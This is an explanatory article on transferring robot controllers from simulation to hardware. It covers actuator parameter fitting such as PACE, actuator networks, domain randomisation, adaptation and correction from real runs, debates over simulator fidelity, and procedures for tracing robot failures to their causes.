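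The chirp also has to be fast enough. Inertia hardly matters in slow motion, so a slow chirp would reveal friction but not armature. The researchers would ideally sweep up to half the policy's rate, or 25 swings a second for a policy that acts 50 times a second, but no suspended robot managed this. Their minimum is twice the highest frequency in the robot's normal movement, which is about 1 swing a second when walking at 1 metre per second. They also use low gains, because stiffer joints respond at higher frequencies that the chirp would miss.

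The gains cannot be fitted along with the joint's inertia and friction when all of these are unknown. If an engineer doubles the gains in the worked example to 80 and 2, and also doubles the inertia to 0.0424 and the viscous friction to 0.1944, every term in the equation doubles and the joint moves exactly as before. Encoders record only movement, so their data would be the same for both sets of values. A search that included the gains would find endless equally good answers, most of them physically wrong. Bjelonic and colleagues therefore take the gains from the robot's settings.

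A known load removes this ambiguity because its inertia is fixed and cannot scale with the other parameters. Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation*, attached a bar of known mass and size to a motor and fitted two gains and the armature together. Twenty-five runs from different starting values gave almost exactly the same result. A related ambiguity arises when the motor reaches its torque limit, because raising the gain then no longer changes the torque. In *Around the World* (2026), researchers could not separate stiffness from armature at this limit on a 270-gram robot, so they kept the stiffness close to the value in the motor's settings.

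### What PACE achieved

The researchers first tested a single hip motor from Tytan because they could also calculate the motor's inertia from its parts. The fitted value was within 2% of the calculated one for the bare motor, and within 15% with a half-kilogram mass attached. Switching on the motor's built-in compensation for friction and magnetic jerkiness raised every fitted inertia by about 0.0081 kg m², about half of the motor's own 0.0165. The robot therefore has to walk with the same motor settings that engineers used when they measured the motor.

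On the complete robot, the fitted armature of one hip joint was 0.106 kg m², about four times what the researchers expected from the motor alone. Part of the difference came from the thigh, whose inertia was 0.023 kg m² in the design files but about 0.079 kg m² in a swing test. The fitted armature thus compensates for errors elsewhere in the model. The simulated leg moves correctly, but its armature no longer describes the motor, and correcting the thigh's inertia would require repeating the fit.

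For ANYmal, the search found a viscous friction of 4 to 5.5 N m s/rad in each joint. The damping gain Kd was only 0.6, so a simulator without joint friction leaves out about nine-tenths of the damping. The researchers trained three walking policies with the same rewards and commanded each to walk at 1 metre per second. The policy trained without an actuator model lost its balance within about three seconds, and a crane caught the robot. The policies trained with PACE and with a neural network model of the motors both walked steadily at about 0.85 metres per second. The missing damping probably explains much of this difference.

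ANYmal then walked 4.12 kilometres on one battery charge, using 32% less energy per unit of weight and distance than in the researchers' earlier record. They credit the fitted simulator, saying the policy learned to walk with straighter knees because it trained without randomised dynamics. But the earlier record came from an older version of ANYmal, and the energy reward was also new, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of PACE. Tytan walked 6.10 kilometres, and Minimal, a largely 3D-printed robot weighing 4 kilograms, climbed 20 steps of a standard staircase in 46 seconds.

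The researchers used PACE on ten more robots, including Sony's robot dog AIBO, the humanoid GR-1 and two robot hands, but they report detailed measurements only for the three main platforms. For Tytan, the fitted simulator still matched the real joints after the researchers more than doubled the gains, which suggests that the parameters describe the joint and not just one recording. *Tune to Learn* (2026), by contrast, refitted the simulation of a Franka arm for every gain setting it compared.

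Other teams have obtained similar improvements. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PACE reduced the joint error of a UR7e robot arm from about 7 degrees to less than 2. The researchers also had to run the same control code in simulation and on the robot, because the two converted gripper forces to joint torques at different points on the arm. In *Around the World*, fitting reduced the servos' error from 28 degrees to about 1.5, and the error was just as small on a servo not included in the fit.

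Delay alone can make a simulated joint move noticeably differently from a real one. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026), researchers measured a servo's friction on a test bench, including how it changes with load and near standstill. They then sent a chirp signal to all 16 joints of a robot hand and shifted the simulated movement in time until it matched the real one. The joint error was 0.45 degrees with these delays in the simulator and 1.14 degrees without them.

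A model with more parameters can describe motors and joints in more detail. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) fits 60 parameters for the humanoid Booster K1, including how long its motors take to build up torque and how much torque the joints lose at high speed. The fitted simulator predicted new movements better than the original. Bjelonic and colleagues warn that adding parameters indiscriminately makes it harder to determine any of them. All of these prediction errors are measured on movement without a task, so a small error does not guarantee that a policy will succeed.

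### Learned actuator networks

PACE assumes that the joint equation has the right form and only its parameters are unknown. Actuator networks drop this assumption. *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) introduced them for an earlier ANYmal, whose motors drive its 12 joints through springs. The springs protect the gears from impacts and let the robot measure torque, but they are hard to describe with equations. An earlier equation-based model was not accurate enough for training a fast walking policy.

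The researchers recorded what the real joints did and trained a neural network to predict each joint's torque from the commands. The simulator used this network in place of the motors, their electronics and their delays, and used ordinary rigid-body physics for the legs. It still ran about a thousand times faster than real time on a personal computer, and no training session took longer than 11 hours.

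One policy trained this way made ANYmal run 25% faster than it ever had. Another, trained to follow speed commands, had an average speed error of 0.143 metres per second under randomly changing commands, compared with 0.231 for the best earlier controller. In forward running, its speed error was 2.2% on hardware, only 1.1 percentage points more than in simulation. A third policy let the robot get up after a fall.

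According to *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026), the main obstacle to wider use of the original method is that it needs torque sensors, which many robots lack. In *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation*, Fey, Margolis and colleagues (2025) trained a version without torque sensors, which a robot used to learn lifting, throwing and dragging.

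Bjelonic and colleagues compared PACE with the network that ANYmal's manufacturer currently uses. With the legs in the air, PACE matched the real joint angles more closely, while the network was off by about 5 degrees at one hip. On the ground, the two policies walked about equally well. PACE needed about 20 seconds of encoder data, while the 2019 network needed about four minutes of data with torque measurements. PACE's own developers made the comparison, but it suggests that a rigid-joint equation with fitted numbers can be good enough for walking, even on a robot with springs in its joints.

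### Gradients, speed limits and linkages

Kovalev and colleagues replaced the evolutionary search with a differentiable simulator. Along with each movement, it calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, so the program can adjust all parameters at once to reduce the error. The researchers tested this on a motor with a gear ratio of 210, using 40-second recordings.

On a new recording, a model with three fitted parameters was off by 0.50 degrees on average, and a small neural network by 0.43. A model trained on torque measurements from a test stand was off by 0.81, mainly because the stand measured only steady speeds. The measurements also lacked heavy braking because the test shafts kept breaking. For the three-parameter model, an evolutionary search found the same values as the gradient-based fit in the same time, about a minute and a half, so gradients offered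 no advantage. Gradients are useful for the network, which has about 1,200 parameters, too many for an evolutionary search to be practical.

The researchers then fitted a simulator's joint settings to a small two-legged robot called miniPi and trained two walking policies, one with the fitted settings and one with the simulator's defaults. In ten runs of 7 seconds each, the policy trained with fitted settings covered 1.64 metres on average and turned 27 degrees off course, while the other covered 1.12 metres and turned 109 degrees. The researchers acknowledge that the default settings are a weak baseline, but many robot models come without fitted joint values.

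Encoder data from gentle movements are little help in predicting how a motor behaves at its limits. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Booster Lab*, therefore measured the torque of the humanoid Booster T1's motors across their speed range. On each curve, torque falls quickly beyond a certain point, and they used the torque and speed at that point as the simulator's limits. For the robot's knee joint, these were 60 newton-metres and 12.57 radians per second, or two turns a second. They calculated the armature from the gear ratio. The real robot ran at up to 2 metres per second, and its hips and knees moved in cycles similar to those in simulation. But the researchers did not test the limits separately, and they still randomised joint stiffness, damping and the mass of the trunk in training.

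Hong and colleagues addressed a simulation error that remains even when the motor values are correct. Many legged robots carry the knee motor near the hip to keep the leg light, and move the lower leg with a rod. The links then form a closed loop, which is harder to simulate than a chain, so developers often simulate an ordinary knee and convert the angles and torques. This conversion puts the rotors' inertia in the wrong place. When the real hip swings while the knee keeps its angle, both motors turn, so the hip has to accelerate both rotors, whereas the simplified hip accelerates only one. With the motors in the worked example, the hip's armature should be 0.0324 kg m² instead of 0.0162.

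The researchers drove the motors and the leg with torques that oscillated at 0.1 to 100 Hz. Friction mainly reduces the response to slow changes, inertia mainly reduces the response to fast ones, and delay shifts the movement in time, so they could estimate the three separately. They added the missing inertia and friction to the simulator and corrected the inertia of the links. These changes reduced the error in joint angles by 81%.

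The effect on forces was easy to miss because every version of the simulator reproduced the robot's back-and-forth rocking on the spot to within 5%. But the force under one foot was off by 27.1 newtons without the correction and by 9.5 newtons with the rotors' inertia in the right place. When the robot walked in circles, the full correction reduced the gap between simulated and real speed from 17.3% to 9.9% over five laps. Training with widely varied leg masses and inertias in the uncorrected simulator widened the gap to 21.5%.

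| Method | Data needed | Sensors needed | Result on hardware | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actuator network | About 4 minutes of movement | Encoders and torque sensors | ANYmal 25% faster than before | Behaviour outside the recorded data |
| PACE | About 20 seconds, legs in the air | Encoders | Steady walking where a policy without an actuator model failed | Springiness, heat, wear, battery limits |
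| Differentiable simulation | 40-second recordings with a known load | Encoders | 46% farther and 75% less turning than with default settings | Heat, battery sag, effects that depend on earlier movement |
| Measured torque and speed limits | A curve for each type of motor | Torque and speed measurement | Running at 2 m/s; no separate test of the limits | Friction and delay |
| Linkage correction | Responses of the motor and the whole leg | Encoders and motor current | Speed gap of 9.9% instead of 17.3% | Backlash, dry friction, springiness |

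The results in the table come from different robots and tasks, so they don't show which methods work better. The methods address different errors, and an engineer could combine the last two with any of the others.

### Changing the motor instead of the simulator

Yamamori and colleagues took the opposite approach and made the real joint behave like the simulated one. They trained policies in a simulator with an idealised joint, then wrote software for each motor's controller to reproduce that joint's behaviour. The software calculates the current that would produce the ideal movement, corrects any remaining error, and estimates and cancels unexplained torques such as friction. This suits joints with high gear ratios, where friction and backlash are too large and irregular for a simple model. A new robot needs new motor software but may not need a new policy.

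In five single-joint trials, the method's average deviation from the simulated angle was 0.15 degrees, compared with 2.8 for the motor's factory controller and 1.9 for a simple hand-tuned one. When a robot arm reached for a target, the method kept its hand 2.6 millimetres from the simulated path on average, compared with 37 for the factory controller and 4.7 for the hand-tuned one, though the hand-tuned controller matched the hand's speed better. The researchers also ran policies on a wheeled robot and a walking humanoid without retraining. The method works only while the motor has torque and speed to spare, so a policy trained on an ideal joint can still command movements that the real motor and battery cannot deliver.

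## Which methods make a trained controller transfer to hardware?

Fitting a simulator to a robot's joints, as PACE does, removes simulation errors that come from the robot itself. It does not help with the slipperiness of the next floor, the weight of the next load or the wear in the gears. Developers handle these differences by training the policy to cope with many conditions, or by using runs on the real robot to correct the simulator or the policy.

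### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation trains one policy in many slightly different simulated worlds:

1. Choose a range for each uncertain quantity, such as a floor friction of 0.3 to 0.8 or a load of 0 to 5 kilograms.
2. At the start of each episode (one training attempt), draw a value from every range and set up the simulator with these values.
3. Run the policy and add up its reward.
4. Adjust the policy to raise its average reward over many episodes, and go back to step 2.

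If ξ stands for the values in one world, p for the distribution they come from, and J(π, ξ) for the expected reward of policy π in that world, training looks for the policy with the highest

E[ J(π, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from p

A made-up example with two floors shows what this average favours. A robot's score is its walking speed, or zero if it falls. It can walk without falling at up to 1.8 metres per second on a dry floor and up to 1.0 on a wet one, and the two floors are equally likely.

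| Behaviour | Score on dry floor | Score on wet floor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always walk at 1.8 m/s | 1.8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Always walk at 1.0 m/s | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Match the speed to the floor | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

A policy that cannot tell the floors apart does best by always walking at 1.0 metre per second. This makes it 44% slower on dry floors, with no benefit if the robot never meets a wet one. If wet floors made up less than 44% of the episodes, always walking fast would have the higher average, and training would produce a policy that falls on every wet floor.

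Training over a range of conditions does not protect a controller from real conditions outside that range. The cautious policy, which always walks at 1.0 metre per second, also falls on an oiled floor where the robot slips above 0.5 metres per second. Adding this floor to training as a third, equally likely world does not prevent the fall, because the cautious policy still has the best average (0.67, against 0.6 for always walking at 1.8 metres per second and 0.5 for always walking at 0.5 metres per second).

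Developers can train for the bad cases instead. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026), a survey of 232 works, describes two ways to do this. One maximises the reward in the worst part of the sampled worlds, and the other trains an opponent to push the robot off balance. In the example, training for the worst floor would make the robot walk at 0.5 metres per second everywhere, 72% slower than it could on a dry floor. He and Xu consider this caution useful when conditions are unknown and failure is expensive, and wasteful otherwise.

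### From synthetic images to a Rubik's Cube

Jakobi varied the arbitrary features of his simulations in the 1990s, and deep learning later made the idea common. In 2017, Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. According to He and Xu, it located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres, and a robot could grasp them. Peng and colleagues (2018) extended the method to physics by varying simulated mass, friction, damping and delay, and their robot arm pushed real objects without further training.

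OpenAI then used both kinds of randomisation to train a policy for a robot hand with 24 joints, which turned an object in its fingers, guided by cameras. In 2019, its physical hand manipulated a Rubik's Cube. For this task, a program set the randomisation ranges, starting from values measured on the real system. It widened a range when the policy did well at its edge and narrowed it when the policy did badly there, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes.

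Randomisation was less successful for legged robots. In 2018, Tan and colleagues found that randomising the simulated physics was not enough to transfer a four-legged robot's policy to hardware. They first had to improve the motor model, and then randomised only what was still uncertain.

Teams now often adjust the randomisation ranges after a poor first run on hardware. In *HuMBLE* (2026), the real Unitree G1 humanoid moved its ankles too stiffly, so the researchers added random bumps to the simulated ground. The bumps began only in the second half of the first training stage, so that the policy could first learn the style of movement on flat ground. For another humanoid, Atlas R1, they randomised joint friction because the real robot's ankle linkage tended to stick.

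### Adapting while the robot runs

The third row of the floor table is open to a policy that can tell the floors apart. The robot has no friction sensor, but its recent measurements contain the information, because a foot on a wet floor slides further than the same command would move it on a dry one. Developers therefore give the policy a short history of measurements and commands. Bao and colleagues write this as

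z = g(h), a = π(o, z)

where h is the recent history, o the current measurements and a the command. The network g condenses the history into z, a short list of numbers that describes the current conditions.

A common way to train g is to use two policies, a teacher and a student. The teacher receives quantities that only a simulator can provide, such as the exact friction and load, and condenses them into its own z. The student learns to match the teacher's z using only the history. Only the student runs on the robot. Some developers skip the teacher and use a network with an internal memory, like the drone policy of Wu and colleagues. Others estimate physical quantities such as friction explicitly with a statistical filter.

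These methods need no real data before deployment. He and Xu report that one of them, rapid motor adaptation (2021), let a small four-legged robot adjust within a fraction of a second. The humanoid Digit walked outdoors without retraining, using a policy that processed its own history much as a language model processes text.

However, the policy itself does not change, and the real measurements affect only its inputs. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, by Dao and Fern (2026), argues that such methods therefore work much like ordinary randomisation and only pick the best match from the worlds seen in training. A robot that can distinguish dry from wet floors may still have no suitable response to oil. The history must also contain evidence of the current conditions, and a robot standing still learns little about the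 floor. *Active Embodiment Identification with Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robots* (2026) addresses this by training a robot to make movements that reveal the properties of its own body.

### Learning a correction from real runs

Conditions outside the training ranges require real data. In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used real data to teach the Unitree G1 athletic movements copied from videos of people. They first trained policies in simulation to follow the movements, then ran the policies on the robot and recorded its motion with its onboard sensors and a motion-capture system, which tracks the body with external cameras.

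When they replayed the recorded commands in the simulator, the simulated robot moved differently. They then trained a second network, the delta-action model, to adjust each command until the simulated motion matched the recording. If f is the simulator, s the state, a the command and Δ the adjustment, the corrected simulator is

next state = f(s, a + Δ(s, a))

If the real motors are weaker than the simulated ones, the real robot barely leaves the ground, and Δ learns to reduce the leg commands until the simulated robot jumps no higher. The researchers then froze Δ and continued training the policy in the corrected simulator, where it had to learn to jump with weak legs. They ran the final policy on the robot without Δ, because the real motors already have the weakness that Δ imitates.

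The method's main drawback is wear on the robot. Correcting all 23 joints would have taken more than 400 recorded clips, but fast movements overheated the motors, and two robots broke during data collection. The researchers therefore corrected only the four ankle joints, whose linkage is hard to model, and 100 clips were enough. For a kick, the average distance between the robot's body parts and their intended positions fell from 61.2 to 50.2 millimetres. For a one-legged basketball celebration that was not in the recordings, it fell from 159 to 112 millimetres.

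The test on the robot covers only these two movements and compares the corrected policy only with the uncorrected one. Gao and colleagues compared ASAP with other methods in simulation, using a second simulator in place of reality. On the hardest movements in one such test, the error was 129 millimetres with ASAP, 175 without correction and 186 after parameter fitting. This is a weak test of parameter fitting, because they fitted masses, the centre of mass and gains, but not friction, armature or delay. A network that corrected the simulator's next state instead of the command also did worse than ASAP, failing a third of the hardest movements. It fitted the recordings too closely, and its errors grew over time.

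In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) replace the simulator with a neural network that predicts the robot's motion. They first train this network alongside a walking policy in a randomised simulator. They then collect a limited batch of real runs, adjust the network to them, and continue training the policy inside the network without using the robot again. The ANYmal audit showed how easily a policy can exploit such a network outside the data it was trained on. To reduce this risk, Dai and colleagues record several versions of the policy, including less finished and deliberately noisy ones, and keep each policy change small so that the policy stays near the recorded behaviour. They tested the method on a two-legged robot that carried up to 80% of its own weight or walked on an oiled surface.

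### Matching distributions of joint measurements

ASAP compares simulation and recording moment by moment, which is difficult with legged robots because a small initial difference soon makes the simulated and real feet land at different times. To prevent this, researchers have to keep resetting the simulator to the robot's true position and speed, which usually requires motion capture.

Dao and Fern avoid the problem by ignoring the order of the measurements. Suppose the real knee moves at 1, 3 and 5 radians per second at three successive moments, and the simulated knee at 3, 5 and 1. Compared moment by moment, the speeds differ by 2.7 on average, although the gait is the same and merely starts later. Sorted by size, both lists read 1, 3, 5, and the difference is zero. For n sorted real values x and simulated values y, the measure is

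W = (1/n) Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|

known as the Wasserstein distance in one dimension. Dao and Fern average it over the joints, separately for joint angles, joint speeds and the policy's commands, and add the three results. Speeds and commands restore some of the information about timing that sorting removes.

In a test with known true values and strong added noise, this measure recovered joint friction and armature with an average error of 19%. Comparing the same kind of data moment by moment gave an error of 86%, or 38% even with perfect knowledge of the body's position and speed.

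Researchers recorded 64 four-second runs on the four-legged Unitree Go2, a little over four minutes in all, without motion capture. An evolutionary search then adjusted small networks that add a correcting torque to the simulated joints, and the policy continued training in the corrected simulator. In one experiment, the researchers tied a spring to a hind leg. The original policy drifted by about 2 metres on some four-second walks and could not walk sideways in one direction. After the correction, it could walk in every direction and ended within half a metre of the target in nearly all of them. In another experiment, the robot walked on its hind legs without a spring. Its forward drift on a 2-metre sideways walk fell from 1.2 to 0.2 metres, but when turning in one direction it drifted 0.25 metres where it had previously stayed in place.

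The best correction depended on the error. When the simulator's only errors were in joint friction and armature, fitting these six numbers fixed the policy, while the networks did not help or made it worse. With a simulated spring, the networks helped, and fitting friction and armature made the policy far worse than the original.

This method needs a first transfer that at least partly works. With the spring attached, the robot failed at fast sideways walking, but recordings of slower walking were enough to fix this. Digit's failed backward walking, described earlier, produced no usable walking data to match, and recordings of its falls could not replace it. A falling robot can land in many ways, and its policy sends erratic commands because such states were rare in training. The search can also match the falls by making the simulated robot fall for a different reason than the real one, and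 a policy trained in that simulation learns to avoid a problem the real robot does not have. ASAP and the method of Dai and colleagues have the same limit because they also learn from what the robot managed to do.

### Mixing simulated and real data

Developers often train camera-guided robot arms on both simulated and real data, for example by starting in simulation and finishing on the real robot. He and Xu describe a 2019 system that converted real and randomised simulated images into one plain simulated style, so the grasping policy always received the same kind of picture. The system succeeded in 70% of real grasps without any real training and in 91% after 5,000 real attempts. The 91% rate was comparable to that of an earlier system trained on 580,000 real attempts.

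The other approach, co-training, mixes simulated and real demonstrations throughout training. If a team pooled 50 real demonstrations with 5,000 simulated ones, only about 1% of the training examples would be real, so it sets a sampling ratio instead, such as one real example for every simulated one. According to *Physical AI*, the simulated scenes do not have to replicate the real ones exactly, but success depends on enough simulated data and a suitable ratio.

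A second survey, *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026), notes that many pipelines that developers describe as trained in simulation also use real data, such as scene scans and recorded failures. A claim that a controller transferred without real data should therefore hold for these uses as well as for the last training step.

### Touch and force in a robot hand

Controllers are harder to transfer to robot hands than to legs because a grasp involves many small contacts at once, and most commercial hands cannot measure the torque in their joints. In *Closing the Reality Gap* (2025), ByteDance's research group Seed combined measurement and randomisation for a hand with five fingers, 12 motors and 120 touch sensors on each fingertip.

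The researchers first measured how much force each motor current produces in slow movements, which let them estimate torque from current. To simulate touch quickly, they calculated the distance from each virtual sensor to the object's surface. If a sensor was inside the object, the simulator counted it as pressed and converted the depth into a force with a model of the fingertip's rubber. They then randomised what remained uncertain, including play in the gears, motor limits at high speed, and the weight, shape and friction of the objects.

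Seed also changed the training task. A policy that learns to pick objects up from a table often finds strange pinches that hold only because of the simulator's unrealistic friction. Seed's simulated hand instead faced upwards and caught falling objects, which favours grips that enclose the object with several fingers. The two policies ran on the real hand without further training. One held objects with a grip strength the user could set, and the other turned a cube in steps of 90 degrees.

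### Randomise the dynamics or measure them?

Critics of randomising the robot's physics argue that it teaches the policy to tolerate the reality gap without narrowing it. Dao and Fern add that randomisation usually varies only fixed quantities such as mass, so it cannot represent an effect like a spring in a joint. Bao and colleagues note that developers still choose the ranges largely by rule of thumb. Critics can also point to two results from the work on motors. ANYmal set its energy record without randomised dynamics, and widely varying another robot's leg masses and inertias increased the gap between its simulated and real speeds.

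Measurement takes work, and Dai and colleagues point out that more data cannot repair a model that lacks the right term. A measured value becomes wrong when the robot picks up a load, and nobody can measure a floor the robot has not yet reached.

Most of the evidence favours measuring first and then randomising narrowly, as Tan and colleagues did in 2018. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026), researchers trained a boat to collect floating waste. Modelling its propulsion more accurately helped more than improving the model of sensor noise, and they randomised only minor factors, and only mildly. They warn that the order of importance may differ in other systems, and recommend finding out which errors a given policy is most sensitive to. Bao and colleagues suggest basing the randomisation ranges on the measurements.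 If repeated fits put a joint's armature between 0.015 and 0.017 kg m², there is no reason to randomise it from 0.005 to 0.03.

The two camps differ less than they seem to, since even PACE's developers randomise the ground. They disagree about the robot's own parameters, which PACE's developers keep fixed after fitting and the Booster Lab researchers still vary in part. ANYmal's energy record does not show which approach is better, because that comparison did not isolate the effect of fixed dynamics.

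### Does more fidelity help?

In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) questioned the assumption that a more detailed simulator transfers better. They trained policies to guide a four-legged robot to a given point indoors by choosing, once a second, how fast its body should move and turn. In the detailed simulations, a controller converted this choice into joint torques 240 times a second, and a physics engine computed every contact. The simple simulation left out the legs and just moved the robot to where the chosen speed would take it.

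The researchers then ran the policies on a real Spot robot, which comes with its manufacturer's walking controller. They ran each type of policy 15 times in an office lobby that was not in the training data.

| Training simulation | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot | Average approaches within 20 cm of an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed physics (Habitat) | 60% | 40% | 41.2 |
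| Detailed physics (iGibson) | 20% | 67% | 12.9 |
| Simple motion (Habitat) | 93% | 100% | 3.1 |
| Simple motion with measured errors | 80% | 100% | 2.8 |

Truong and colleagues give two explanations. The simple simulation was much faster, so in a comparison using another robot the policy got ten times as much practice in less than half the training time. The detailed simulations also modelled a different walking controller from the one on the real Spot, whose code is not public, and the policies adapted to details that the real robot did not share. The experiment cannot separate these causes. It shows that wrong detail can be worse than none, but accurate detail can still help. When the researchers added movement errors measured on the real Spot, the simple simulation improved and the robot took shorter routes. They also say that their approach does not suit dexterous hands or walking itself,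 for which accurately simulated contact is essential.

Later studies of robot arms support higher fidelity, particularly in images. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), more realistic rendering consistently raised real-world success rates over five tasks. More realistic physics helped less, even though the comparison used deliberately extreme values for gravity, friction and bounce. *High-Fidelity Simulated Data Generation for Real-World Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation Learning* (2025) reports that policies trained only in scenes reconstructed from real images did almost as well as policies trained on real data. The gap was larger in a similar system that He and Xu describe, where success rates averaged 86.25% for policies trained in simulation and 97.5% for those trained on real data.

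*Task-Relevant Feature-Dynamics Fidelity Enables Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Ultrasound Scanning* (2026) found that how well a policy guided a real ultrasound probe depended more on whether the simulated image changed correctly when the probe moved than on how realistic single images were. Neither that realism nor success in simulation was sufficient to predict performance on the real probe.

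A simple feedback loop shows why. Suppose the probe is e millimetres from its target, and the policy estimates this distance from the image and corrects 80% of it at each step. If the real image shifts s times as much per millimetre as the simulated one, and also has a constant error of b millimetres, then

e_new = (1 − 0.8 s) e − 0.8 b

With s = 1 and b = 2, the probe settles 2 millimetres from the target, which may be acceptable. With s = 3 and b = 0, each correction overshoots and increases the error by 40%. An image that looks slightly wrong everywhere can therefore still guide the probe, but a realistic image that responds wrongly to movement makes it miss.

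This also helps explain the conflicting results on fidelity. Truong's policy commanded only the speed of the body, and Spot's own controller moved the legs, so a simulation without legs still responded to each command roughly as the robot did. For a policy that works from camera images, the response to a command includes how the picture changes as the arm moves. For Seed's hand, it includes the force on each fingertip, which a simulation without contact could not provide.

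## How do engineers trace a failure on a real robot to its cause?

Fitted simulators and varied training cannot prevent every failure on hardware. When a robot does fail, engineers look for the earliest abnormal measurement and then test one possible cause at a time. They look for the earliest one because, by the time a robot falls, feedback has spread the original error to every joint and nearly every measurement looks abnormal.

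In a hypothetical case, a humanoid robot turns left reliably in simulation but sometimes falls to the right during the same turn on hardware.

### Secure the robot and save the evidence

Before anyone repeats the turn, the team hangs the robot from a crane on a slack rope that bears weight only if the robot falls. *From Festival Video to the Stage* describes a similar routine that Hesham Shehata of the Tokyo company Arithmer used with a dancing humanoid. Each new controller had to complete a clean run under the crane before it ran without one, and no trial took place with the battery below 30 to 40%.

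A standing humanoid would fall if its power were cut, so its safe state is usually damping mode, in which the motors resist movement but hold no pose and the robot sinks. During risky handovers between controllers, a watchdog program switched Shehata's robot to damping if it tilted by more than 20 degrees. For a robot arm holding an object, *Physical AI*, the monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, instead recommends supporting the object and limiting any further load, because moving the arm back to an earlier pose does not put the object back.

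The engineers then save the logs and an exact copy of the software before they restart the robot or update anything. The copy includes the policy, the code that prepares its inputs and converts its outputs, the controller settings, the firmware and the calibration. A change in any of these can invalidate earlier test results. *AGILE* (Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA workflow for training humanoids that also records the training code for every run, including uncommitted edits.

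The log should contain commands as well as measurements such as motor currents, temperatures and battery voltage. Recording at a high rate uses processor time and can delay the controller, so engineers have to measure its effect.

The recordings also need a common clock. A camera's time stamp may mark the exposure or the arrival of the image, and filtering can delay a force reading. In the invented case, the right knee starts to behave abnormally at 12.40 seconds, and the body starts to tilt abnormally at 12.55 seconds. If the tilt sensor's clock is 0.2 seconds slow, the tilt appears in the log at 12.35 seconds, before the knee fault, and the engineers look for a balance fault when the cause is in the leg. They can find the offset by knocking the leg, which causes nearly simultaneous spikes in the motor and tilt readings, and comparing the spikes' logged times.

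Engineers also need to know how old each measurement was when the controller used it. *Physical AI* gives the example of a model that needs only 5 milliseconds to compute an action, but whose input has waited 100 milliseconds in a queue. Engineers who logged only computing times would miss this delay.

### Find the first signal that departs from its prediction

The prediction can come from a simulation of the same turn or from recordings of successful turns. Some signals normally vary more than others, so engineers compare each deviation with the usual spread:

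score = |measured − predicted| ÷ usual spread

When a knee and the body are both 3 degrees off, the knee scores 6 because it normally stays within half a degree of its prediction, while the body scores only 1.5 because it normally sways by 2 degrees.

Engineers narrow the search by comparing the commands with the measurements. If the commands suited the measurements but the knee did not follow them, they examine the motor, the gearbox, the power supply and the load. If the measurements were right but the commands were not, they examine the policy and the software around it. If two sensors contradict each other, they examine the sensors. In the invented case, the knee's target matches the simulation, but the real knee lags 6 degrees behind that target. Molnar and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to find the late foot contact in their four-legged robot.

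Status messages are weaker evidence than measurements. *DeepInsight II* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot from the Chinese company XPENG that had to walk up to a person and greet them. The navigation program reported success once the robot reached the right place, even if it faced the wrong way, but the greeting program needed it to face the person. In a separate test of this step, 8 of 10 attempts failed until the researchers added the direction the robot faced to the condition for success.

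One diagnostic program checks each reported state against a state reconstructed independently from the log. Three of eight runs on the physical robot failed wholly or partly, and in two of those three the program agreed with human judges about where the fault lay.

### Replay the same commands in simulation and on hardware

In command replay, engineers send the same recorded commands to the simulator and the robot without running the policy, so the policy cannot cause any difference between the two motions. NVIDIA's *Sim-to-Real Strategy 4* describes this procedure for SAGE, an open-source tool. SAGE takes a file of target angles for each joint over time and runs it in Isaac Sim and on the robot. It records each joint's position, speed and torque, and shows which joints differ most.

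The comparison has to cover individual joints because small errors add up along an arm. Play in the gears is a particular problem on the low-cost SO-101 arm. One degree of play at the shoulder moves a hand 40 centimetres away by 7 millimetres, and the elbow and wrist add their own errors.

Engineers can narrow down the cause of a failure by comparing several kinds of error, because different causes affect different measures. Li and colleagues compared simulation and hardware on 25 movements with the Unitree G1 humanoid, running each movement three times on the robot. They ran the policy in both settings instead of replaying commands, and started the simulator from the robot's measured position. For one controller, the error in joint angles was 22% larger on the robot, but the error in joint speeds was only 2% larger. They associate angle errors with steady offsets, and speed errors with delay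 and damping, so this pattern suggests an offset. For a low-latency version of the controller, the speed error was 10% larger on the robot and the sharpest jerks were 36% larger, which suggests rougher movement as well.

Engineers also test the software by feeding the recorded measurements into the saved policy on a desktop computer. The policy should produce the recorded commands. If it doesn't, the robot was running something other than the saved copy, or the log is incomplete. Like any open-loop test, this one cannot show whether a repaired policy would have kept the robot upright.

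Command replay is least reliable when the robot touches something. *R2S-Eval* (2026), which rebuilds real robot-arm runs in a simulator, reports that a slight error in an object's starting position can change the moment of contact and turn a real success into a simulated failure. Its program moves the object by up to a centimetre, turns it and tries again, stopping when the replay succeeds or after eight attempts. This is a sensible way to produce simulated recordings but a poor way to diagnose a fault, because adjusting the object until the replay succeeds can hide the difference between the simulation and the real robot that an engineer is looking for. Replay is also unreliable for a balancing robot, because its recorded corrections suit the real body's movements and not the simulated one's. Engineers therefore start with the arm moving freely or the robot hanging in the air.

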